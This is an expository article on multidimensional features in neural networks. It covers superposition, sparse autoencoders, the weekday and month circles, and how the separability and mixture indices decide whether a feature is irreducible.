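# Multidimensional features in neural networks and how to locate their boundaries

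## Features, directions and weight matrices

A multidimensional feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents with two or more numbers taken together. Most of the properties that researchers have studied seem to need only one. The standard example of a multidimensional feature is the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied language models, which are networks that have learned to predict the next word of a text. They found that several of these models represent the seven days around a circle in calendar order, so each day's position takes two coordinates to specify.

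Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained network to work out what computation it performs. They break the network into parts that a person can understand one at a time, and they have usually looked for parts with a single dimension. If some parts have more than one dimension, researchers need a way to tell where one part ends and the next begins.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

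A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using numbers called weights, and produces a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation vector. A vector with two entries is a point in a plane. Similarly, a vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space, where lengths and angles work the same way as in a plane.

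Present-day language models are transformers, and their most important activation vectors belong to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each token (a word or piece of a word) starts with its own vector. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

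If one rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the network's outputs would stay exactly the same, so no single entry of this vector is special. Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a line through the origin, specified by a vector w of length one that points along it. The dot product w·h measures how much of an activation vector h lies along w. To compute it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. When researchers say a layer "reads" a direction, they mean only that it computes this dot product.

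Several directions span a subspace. Two directions span a plane, and locating a vector's projection in that plane takes two dot products.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is approximately a sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature on the current input:

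h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 and w₁ is its direction. The strengths may depend on the text in very complicated ways, but the step from strengths to activation vector has to be this simple. The best-known evidence is older than transformers. In early word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

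Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that this formulation combines two separate claims, first that every feature is one-dimensional, and second that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much more fundamental. If it were false, researchers would have to rethink what weights mean, whereas most of their methods would still work if some features had several dimensions. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first claim. Their weekday circle lies in a plane, and the component in that plane adds to the rest of the activation vector in the ordinary way.

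The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively favoured defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron (a single entry of an activation vector). They wanted a definition that counts "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" as only a mixture of features. This requires deciding where one feature ends and another begins, which looks easy when features are one-dimensional.

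### Five features in two dimensions

A dot product reads a feature perfectly when all the feature directions are perpendicular. But a thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions, surely fewer than the number of properties a language model has to represent. Storing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly, is called superposition.

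The overlap has a price. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, split the reading of a feature into a signal and cross-talk. For directions of length one,

w₁·h = f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂ + (w₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the wanted strength. The others are contributions from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to w₁.

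Suppose five features in a plane have unit vectors as their directions, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two corners apart have a dot product of −0.81. The table shows the value read along each direction for some activation vectors in this plane.

| Active features | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
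|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3, each at strength 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2, at strength 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 is active alone, subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then replacing negative values with zero (a common network operation called a ReLU) leaves only feature 1, at a reduced strength of 0.69. This method fails in the other two rows. Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation vector as feature 2 at strength 0.62, so no later computation can distinguish the two cases. The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and two seldom occur at once.

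Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements in training. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with dot products and a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the neat shapes. Real networks also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

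### Sparse autoencoders

The researchers chose the toy network's five features and could look up their directions, but nobody knows the list of features in a language model. To estimate that list, researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the language model's activation vectors.

It has two halves. The encoder multiplies an activation vector h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. This yields a long list of strengths z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, most of them zero. Each entry of the list is a latent. The decoder holds one direction d for every latent and rebuilds the activation vector as a constant vector b plus a weighted sum:

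ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training aims to keep the rebuilt vector ĥ close to h with few latents active on any one input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths.

The pentagon shows why the penalty matters. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down could rebuild any point in the plane without error. But if feature 1 points right, feature 2 at strength 1 would need two active latents, with strengths 0.31 and 0.95, which sum to 1.26. A latent that points along feature 2 can represent it alone, at strength 1. The two dictionaries are equally accurate, but the penalty is lower for the one that uses the pentagon's own five directions.

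Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer of a very small transformer. The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Shi and colleagues therefore prefer the word "latent" for what an SAE finds and keep "feature" for what the network represents. Researchers have to show whether the two coincide. Each latent has exactly one direction, so an SAE describes everything in one-dimensional pieces, even if the network's features are multidimensional.

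### Weight matrices as sums of simple pieces

Weights have directions, as activation vectors do. A layer's weights form one or more matrices, and a matrix W turns an activation vector h into a new vector Wh. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It takes the dot product v·h of the activation with a single direction v, and outputs a single direction u multiplied by the result. Any component of h perpendicular to v has no effect on the output.

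Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them that will do. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two pieces:

- a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 2);
- a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1).

For h = (2, 0), both dot products are 2. The first piece writes 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 4), and the second writes (2, −2). The sum is (6, 2), which matches the output of the whole matrix.

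The same matrix can also be divided into a piece that reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 1) and a piece that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 3). On h = (2, 0), this second pair also gives (6, 2), but only its first piece contributes, because the other reads zero. On h = (1, 1), both pieces of the new pair contribute, whereas only the first piece of the original pair does. The matrix alone does not determine which division is right. Choosing one requires looking at the inputs that actually occur or bringing in some further principle.

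Some evidence suggests that trained networks pass information between layers in a fairly small number of directions. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, describes how early layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there.

### Ablation and steering

Being able to read a property from an activation vector does not mean that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input can be read with dot products even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To test whether a network uses a property, one has to intervene in the network's computation.

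Ablation means removing or shrinking something and watching what changes. To ablate the direction w from h, one subtracts h's component along w, which is (w·h)w. With the earlier numbers, h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), this leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with w is zero. One can also ablate a neuron, an SAE latent or a rank-one piece of a weight matrix. The outcome may depend heavily on the network. The survey reports an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which ablating a single neuron that detects French text raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The outcome may also depend on the input. Deleting the piece that reads (1, 1) from the matrix above reduces the output for (1, 1) to zero but doesn't change the output for (1, −1).

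Steering means moving an activation vector, for instance by adding a multiple of w, to see how the output changes. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) did this with the weekday circle. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation vector for the day in equal steps around the circle, and recorded how later layers and the predicted next words changed.

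### The puzzle of the weekday circle

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees, and there are at least three ways to describe its position. The first is a list of seven strengths, with a 1 in second place and 0 everywhere else, where each day has its own direction and the seven directions happen to lie in the same plane. The second is a pair of coordinates, (0.62, 0.78), in a plane that forms a single two-dimensional feature. The third is the angle alone, a single quantity that runs around the circle and also has meaningful values between the days. All three put the days at the same seven points, so we can't choose among them by looking at a picture of the circle.

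Separate directions are a more plausible explanation of the circle than the picture suggests. The pentagon was a ring of five unrelated features, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give an example that uses the months themselves. They trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text, so each word was a separate feature by construction. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because the months occur together in a cyclic pattern in the data. The autoencoder was not a language model, but the result shows that a circle can arise from features known to be separate.

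Anthropic's note suggests checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that it represents the day of the week as a single continuous quantity. In the steering experiment by Gupta and colleagues, however, the model behaved more as if it had seven distinct states than a continuous ring. Even if they are right, seven states in a plane could be one two-dimensional feature with seven values or seven one-dimensional features. Choosing between these requires a definition of what makes two dimensions part of the same feature.

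## When several dimensions make one feature

A feature's boundary can concern its dimensions or its values. For the day of the week, the question about dimensions is which directions of activation space represent the weekday rather than something else. The question about values is which points on the weekday plane represent anything, which could be the whole disc, the ring, or only seven spots on the ring. The steering experiment by Gupta and colleagues addresses the question about values and leaves the one about dimensions open.

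Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, separate the two questions in their notation. They give every feature a subspace and a set of possible values, with a distance between any two values. The set may be a single value (if the feature can only be present or absent), seven values, a tree of categories, an interval or a circle. They assume a continuous one-to-one match between values and directions in the subspace. The directions therefore form a shape with the same connections and holes as the set of values, so a circle of values gives a loop and seven separate values give seven separate points. But they take the list of features as given, and their notation contains no test of whether two dimensions belong to the same feature. Engels and colleagues propose such a test.

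### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels and colleagues start from a very permissive definition. A d-dimensional feature is any function that maps some of the possible inputs to lists of d numbers. It is active on those inputs and inactive on all others. For example, a function that maps each whole-number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on those tokens. But a function that maps each city to its latitude and the number of letters in its name would count as a two-dimensional feature. The definition therefore needs a test that separates true multidimensional features from lists of smaller ones.

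The test looks at how the values of f are distributed over the inputs on which f is active. One may rotate the coordinates, shift the origin, and cut the list of numbers into two shorter lists, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and cut satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- **The parts are independent:** p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so that knowing a reveals nothing about b. Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable and suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example.
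- **The feature is a mixture:** p(a, b) = m p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − m) p₂(a, b). Here m is a share between 0 and 1, and δ(b) is a spike with all its probability at b = 0. On a share m of the inputs the feature takes up only the dimensions of a, and the other inputs lie elsewhere. Their example is the breed of a dog in a one-hot encoding, which has one coordinate per breed and sets exactly one of them to 1 and the rest to 0.

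A feature is irreducible if no choice satisfies either condition. The definition needs both conditions. The breed coordinates are far from independent, since a 1 for "poodle" guarantees a 0 for "beagle", so a test for independence alone would classify the whole list of breeds as one irreducible feature. Latitude and longitude always occur together, so a test for mixtures alone would classify them as a single feature.

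Real data never satisfy these equations exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each condition with a degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), with I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

I(a; b) is the mutual information of a and b, the average number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the minimum runs over all rotations and cuts. If S(f) is zero, some rotation makes the parts independent. If S(f) is high, the parts are dependent however the feature is split.

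The ε-mixture index is

Mε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

The vector v is a direction in the feature's own space, c is a number that shifts the zero point, P is the share of inputs that satisfy the inequality, and E is an average over inputs. The tests use a tolerance ε of 0.1. In two dimensions, v·f + c = 0 is the equation of a line, so the index is the largest share of inputs that fits into a narrow band around any line. The square root widens the band when the points are more spread out, so a change of units has no effect. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

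### Seven points on a circle

Suppose the seven days are equally likely and sit at equal distances around a circle of radius one, with Monday at angle zero. The horizontal coordinate is 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. The vertical coordinate is different for every day. Anyone who knows the vertical coordinate therefore knows the day, and with it the horizontal coordinate. So the mutual information is simply the uncertainty in the horizontal coordinate:

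(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂ (7/2) = 0.40 + 1.55 = 1.95 bits.

No rotation brings the mutual information between the two coordinates below 1.95 bits, so the days do not separate. Two days share a coordinate only when the line joining them is perpendicular to that axis. The lines joining pairs of days run in seven directions, spaced 180/7 or about 26 degrees apart, and no two of those directions are perpendicular. At most one coordinate can therefore have ties, which gives 1.95 bits. If neither has ties, the mutual information is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

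The seven days do not form much of a mixture either. A line meets a circle in at most two points, so it can pass through at most two of the days, and with ε = 0.1 the band is too narrow to include a third day. The mixture index is therefore 2/7, or 0.29. A one-hot encoding with seven perpendicular directions would have an index of at least 0.86, because each coordinate would be zero on six of the seven days.

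The table applies the same arithmetic to other arrangements of equally likely points in a plane.

| Arrangement | Least mutual information (bits) | Largest share on one line |
|---|---|---|
| Seven points evenly spaced on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Twelve points evenly spaced on a circle | 1.58 | 0.17 |
| Five points evenly spaced on a circle | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| Four points evenly spaced on a circle | 0 | 0.50 |
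| Three-by-three grid | 0 | 0.33 |

In a grid, the standard case of independent coordinates, knowing a point's column doesn't help predict its row, so the information is zero. Four seasons placed evenly around a circle form the corners of a square, so they also separate perfectly into two independent coordinates, left or right and up or down. By this definition, the circle of seasons would be two one-dimensional features while the circle of days is one two-dimensional feature, although both represent cycles.

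The zero for the square also depends on the exact positions of its four points. If they shifted slightly, so that no two of the lines joining them were parallel or perpendicular, the least information would jump from 0 to 1.5 bits. In practice, Engels and colleagues sort the points into bins, which hides such small shifts.

Taken literally, the mixture formula makes any finite set of points reducible. Even the seven days are reducible, because a line through two of them holds 2/7 of the probability and the other five lie off that line. For features with discrete values, the index therefore has to replace the definition, and irreducibility becomes a matter of degree.

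Neither index depends on which day is where, so both would stay the same if Tuesday and Friday changed places. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, argues that the order is the interesting part of the weekday result. It is more surprising that the days lie in calendar order than that they lie close together or even share a subspace. Irreducibility concerns the dimensions of the plane, so the order has to be a separate finding.

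### Superposition with multidimensional features

Engels and colleagues use irreducible features to restate the superposition hypothesis. In their multidimensional version,

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now an irreducible feature with a small number of dimensions, and Vᵢ is a matrix that maps its values into activation space. Any two unit vectors from the subspaces of different features must have a dot product close to zero. The new hypothesis is stricter than the old one, which allowed a two-dimensional feature to be written as two one-dimensional features and did not limit how strongly those two could depend on each other.

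They also prove that the number of features such a space can hold is at least exponential in d/k², where d is the dimension of activation space and k is the largest dimension of any feature. Going from one dimension to two therefore divides the exponent in this lower bound by four. Their upper bound is far higher, and they do not know where the true maximum lies between the two. If it is near the lower bound, a network could fit many more features by storing each one in as few dimensions as possible.

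The pentagon of five unrelated features is a hard case for this picture. When each feature is active alone at full strength, the five points have a minimum mutual information of 1.52 bits, and no line passes through more than two of them. The plane therefore counts as one irreducible two-dimensional feature under the indices. Engels and colleagues could reply that directions with a dot product of −0.81 are too far from perpendicular to count as separate features under their hypothesis. But the toy network can still recover each of the five when it is active alone. The circle of months in the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues raises the same difficulty. A ring of points with a high S and a low M is thus compatible with describing the weekday plane either as seven directions that share a plane or as one two-dimensional feature.

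### Linear without being one-dimensional

Chris Olah's account of linearity, in the 2024 note from Anthropic, rests on addition and scaling, which limit a feature's shape but not its number of dimensions. If scaling a feature changes its intensity, each value of a multidimensional feature must lie on its own ray from the zero point, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. As the intensity falls, the whole shape shrinks towards the zero point.

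The weekday circle seems to fit this. In the clusters of SAE latents that Engels and colleagues studied, the direction of greatest variation usually represented intensity, and the circle's radius grew along that direction. They suggest thinking of the structure as a cone.

Each ray has a fixed meaning and behaves exactly like a one-dimensional feature. A researcher who reads "Tuesday" with a dot product, or steers towards it by adding a vector, gets the same result whether Tuesday is its own feature or one value of a larger feature. So the many successful experiments with single directions support the claim that features add and scale, but they don't show that features are one-dimensional. Olah describes a linear multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. It is then unclear what would make the collection one feature. Olah only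 suggests checking whether the values are continuous and whether some particular set of one-dimensional features describes the shape especially naturally, and doubts that any of these definitions will last.

Other researchers use "linear" for the one-dimensional claim, which causes confusion. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the weekday circle among the counterexamples to the view that networks represent all features linearly. Olah does not consider it a counterexample. Under the survey's proposed definition, which is close to Olah's view, a feature is linearly represented if multiplying the activation vector by a matrix and adding a constant recovers the feature accurately enough. An ideal weekday circle would meet this definition because, at every point on it, the largest of the seven dot products with the days' directions is the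 one for the correct day.

### Hard cases

Latitude and longitude are only roughly independent, because land is unevenly spread over the globe. A place at 45 degrees south is likely to be in New Zealand or the south of South America, so one can infer a good deal about its longitude from its latitude. On average, the effect can be small. Suppose that 30% of the places a text mentions lie in the north-west, 50% in the north-east, and 10% in each southern quarter. Then the mutual information between north/south and east/west is less than 0.01 bits. A finer grid would capture the shapes of continents and give a larger number. Whether the pair counts as separable depends on the threshold one chooses, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of reducibility are possibly subjective.

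The answer also depends on how the network stores the two numbers. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) offers an explanation of why large language models place celestial objects on a sphere. Two angles specify a position in the sky. If the objects were scattered evenly over the sky, their height above the equator and their angle around the axis would be independent. But the three coordinates of a point on the sphere satisfy x² + y² + z² = 1, so no rotation makes them independent, and the test of Engels and colleagues allows only rotations and shifts. The same two quantities would be separable if the network stored them on a flat plane, but would form one irreducible feature on a sphere. One therefore cannot tell whether a feature is reducible from the concept alone, without knowing how the network represents it.

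A network could plausibly represent colour in at least two ways. *One-dimensional vs multi-dimensional features*, a forum post explaining Olah's distinction, contrasts three directions for redness, greenness and blueness with a disc of hues in which every hue has its own ray. Both are linear in Olah's sense. Engels and colleagues would call the three-direction version reducible if the amounts of red, green and blue vary independently in the data, and the hues irreducible if they form a ring. Modell and colleagues found roughly such a ring in an OpenAI model's embeddings of colour names, with the names in the order of the colour wheel. However, they had first removed greyish and very bright colours. Grey has no hue and therefore no obvious place on the ring, so including it might well have filled part of the middle.

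A plot of the ring may also leave out some of the feature's dimensions. Modell and colleagues replotted the weekday circle in three dimensions and found that it bends noticeably into the third. They suggest that this happens because a layer takes dot products with its input, so storing a quantity z and its square along separate directions helps if later layers use both. A quantity with a single degree of freedom can then occupy a curve through several dimensions. The test of Engels and colleagues sensibly keeps z and z² together as one feature, because z determines z² and the two coordinates are therefore dependent.

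A two-dimensional Gaussian is always separable, because it can be rotated so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent. If the Gaussian is round, every rotation works, so the feature is reducible under the definition, but the definition doesn't determine which two features it reduces to. A Gaussian feature would also be reducible under the definition even if a network always used it as a whole.

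An older result from signal processing shows that this ambiguity is confined to Gaussians, so independence does fix a boundary among the other dimensions. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis defined a random vector as irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. He proved that, under mild conditions, every random vector splits into irreducible independent parts in only one way, apart from the order of the parts, the choice of coordinates within each part, and any Gaussian portion.

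Theis allows any invertible change of coordinates, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. The difference matters under superposition, where a test limited to rotations can make two independent features look joined merely because their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose two independent on/off properties have directions 60 degrees apart, and all four combinations are equally common. The four points form the corners of a rhombus, and the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations is one bit. Stretching the rhombus into a square, as Theis would allow, reduces it to zero.

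### Dependence on the data

All of these results came from the positions of the points and how often each one occurs, without using the network's weights. This is the main objection to the definition, and *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, another essay written at Apollo Research, makes it in a general form. The essay distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of activation vectors, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. For example, a network might treat two inputs, x and y, as entirely unrelated. If every (x, y) pair in the data lies on some complicated curve, x and y each give a lot of information about the other, so they would count as a single irreducible feature even though the network never uses the relationship.

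Another of the essay's examples has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. They are represented at the corners of a square, with colour running left to right and shape running up and down, and later layers read colour and shape independently. If all four kinds are equally common, the mutual information between colour and shape is zero, and the plane is correctly split into the two. If the network stays the same but blue squares and red circles make up 45% of the data each and the other two kinds 5% each, colour and shape share 0.53 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers the mutual information slightly, to 0.47 bits, and puts 90% of the inputs on a single diagonal line. A mixture whose main direction runs from "blue square" to "red circle" then scores better on the indices, even though no layer reads that direction.

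Engels and colleagues concede that their definition is "purely statistical" and not based on interventions. They had also considered a definition based on interventions, in which one chooses a set of prompts, such as 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and an outcome, such as the day the model ranks highest. One then finds the smallest subspace in which replacing the component of one prompt's activation vector with another prompt's component always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if this subspace has more than one dimension. It is reducible if the subspace splits into two perpendicular parts such that running the rest of the network on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same outcome as running it on both together.

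This definition is about what the network does, but Engels and colleagues rejected it as their main definition because it needs a specific set of prompts, which a researcher searching for unknown features does not have. It, too, depends on the inputs, since a different set of prompts could give a different subspace.

One reply to the objection is that the data are not foreign to the network, because training on data shaped it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle of months in word-embedding models, and they find that the predicted geometry matches large language models. The geometry persists even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months together,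 which they attribute to an underlying variable that also influences many other words. If statistics of this kind produce the representation, defining features statistically is at least a reasonable approach, provided that the researcher's inputs resemble the training data.

But if the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle, finding a circle is weak evidence that the network computes with it. Apollo Research similarly argues in its essay on feature geometry that a dataset contains far more structure than a model uses, and that a method of analysis may bring out structure the model doesn't use.

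Symmetry also suggests a notion of irreducibility that depends less on frequencies. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the work on months to other symmetries, using the irreducible representations of group theory. In that theory, a space is irreducible if it contains no smaller subspace that all the symmetries preserve. Moving every day forward by one turns the weekday circle by 51 degrees, and no line in the plane stays in place under that turn. The plane is therefore irreducible in this sense too, as long as the coordinates are real numbers. The plane of the four seasons is also irreducible in this sense, even though its coordinates are statistically independent, because moving every season forward by one is a quarter turn, which moves every line. This notion applies only to features with a symmetry, and dog breeds have no obvious one.

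A more modest reply is to narrow the scope of the definition. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation in the activations from its use in later computation. They also argue that a claim about either is well-defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset. On this reading, irreducibility is a claim about formation relative to a dataset, and the result for the skewed sample of coloured shapes is true of that sample. This seems to be the most defensible reading, but it greatly weakens the definition. A boundary that moves when the inputs change, while every weight stays the same, cannot by itself be a boundary in the network's computation. To find a computational boundary, researchers have to intervene on the candidate feature or define features by the network's mechanisms from the start.

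## Searching for multidimensional features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers need a candidate feature before they can score it with the separability and mixture indices. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has activation vectors with 768 entries, and a space of that size contains infinitely many planes. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to narrow the choice. They grouped latents with similar directions and treated the subspace spanned by each group as a possible multidimensional feature.

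### Why similar latents might belong together

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose a network stores an irreducible two-dimensional feature, such as a circle. Two latents could span its plane, but most points on the circle would then need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If the dictionary is large enough, the autoencoder can reduce this penalty by placing many latents around the circle, so that a few nearby latents can reconstruct any point. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, and a clustering algorithm can group them.

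Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data. In an SAE with two latents, both were active on every point of a circle. With ten, the latents spread out around the circle and only some were active on each point. They then placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Clustering separated the latents of the two circles, and rebuilding the data from one cluster at a time recovered each circle almost exactly. But they had set the number of clusters to two, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

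### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Once an SAE has been trained, the search runs as follows:

1. Cluster the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Run the SAE on many activation vectors, set every latent outside one cluster to zero, and rebuild the vectors from what remains. Skip inputs on which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt vectors. The first is the direction in which they vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.
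4. Project the vectors onto the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, compute both indices in each plane, and average them.
5. Rank the clusters by S × (1 − M), the separability index times one minus the mixture index, and look at the plots.

The second step matters because an activation vector also contains everything else the model represents about the text, which could hide a small circle.

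For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used an SAE that another researcher had published. They grouped its latents by spectral clustering, which treats the latents as a network weighted by similarity and divides it into a chosen number of strongly linked groups. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs on over a billion tokens. These SAEs had too many latents for spectral clustering, so they instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took each connected group as a cluster.

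| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer searched | 7 | 8 |
| Latents | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Clear circular features | days, months, years of the 20th century | days, months |

In both models the days and months lay around their circles in calendar order. Mistral's circles also had points for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", between December and January. Modell and colleagues later measured how closely the order of the GPT-2 years along their curve matches the calendar and found a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means perfect order.

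Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, so the indices narrow the search considerably. However, Engels and colleagues had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores agree with human judgement on three known cases. The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. When they ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by one of its two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th, where a researcher who inspected only the top hundred would have missed them.

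The scores also depend on the amount of data. Engels and colleagues estimate mutual information by sorting the points of each plane into a 40 by 40 grid. When there are few points, chance coincidences look like dependence. For 1,000 points scattered independently over a square, the estimate would be roughly 0.4 bits instead of zero, while for 100,000 points the error would be below 0.01 bits. A cluster that is seldom active can therefore get an inflated separability index.

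### What the clustering decides in advance

The indices test whether a cluster's dimensions can be split, but not whether a dimension outside the cluster belongs with those inside it. The clustering therefore determines much of the boundary before any testing.

For example, Gupta and colleagues found that in sentences that name both an hour and a weekday, the hour varies along a direction almost perpendicular to the weekday plane. The latents for hour and day would therefore probably end up in different clusters, and the search would never test whether the two form a single feature.

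A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighboring latents are 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, so the Mistral procedure would join them. With five latents, neighbors are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so the procedure would leave them isolated and miss the circle even if the SAE reconstructed it perfectly. The procedure can also wrongly group latents, since a chain of similar latents can connect two that are perpendicular to each other.

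Engels and colleagues varied the threshold and looked for the weekday cluster each time. At low thresholds nearly all the latents merged into one cluster, and at high thresholds each latent formed its own cluster. The weekday cluster appeared in between, over a range they consider reasonably stable. But they could recognise the right range only because they already knew which cluster they were looking for, which isn't possible when the feature is unknown.

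Cosine similarity may be the wrong measure for grouping latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that latents that together span a subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and that latents for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. They compared five measures on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to recover the three groups. Two measures based on when latents are active worked best, one of which was conditional co-activation, or how often one latent is active when another is.

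The other came from the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets. Here each latent i has a state sᵢ, equal to 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. A strongly positive coupling means that the two tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one means that each tends to be inactive when the other is active. Both count as evidence that the latents belong to the same feature. Including negative couplings seems right for the weekdays, since latents for Monday and Tuesday may share a circle because they are almost never active on the same word.

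This might explain why Engels and colleagues, according to one of them, found interesting clusters when they grouped latents by cosine similarity but not when they used a simpler measure, how often the latents were active together. Yet conditional co-activation, which doesn't reward exclusion either, did well in the later comparison. Nine latents chosen with the help of labels are too few to settle which measure is better.

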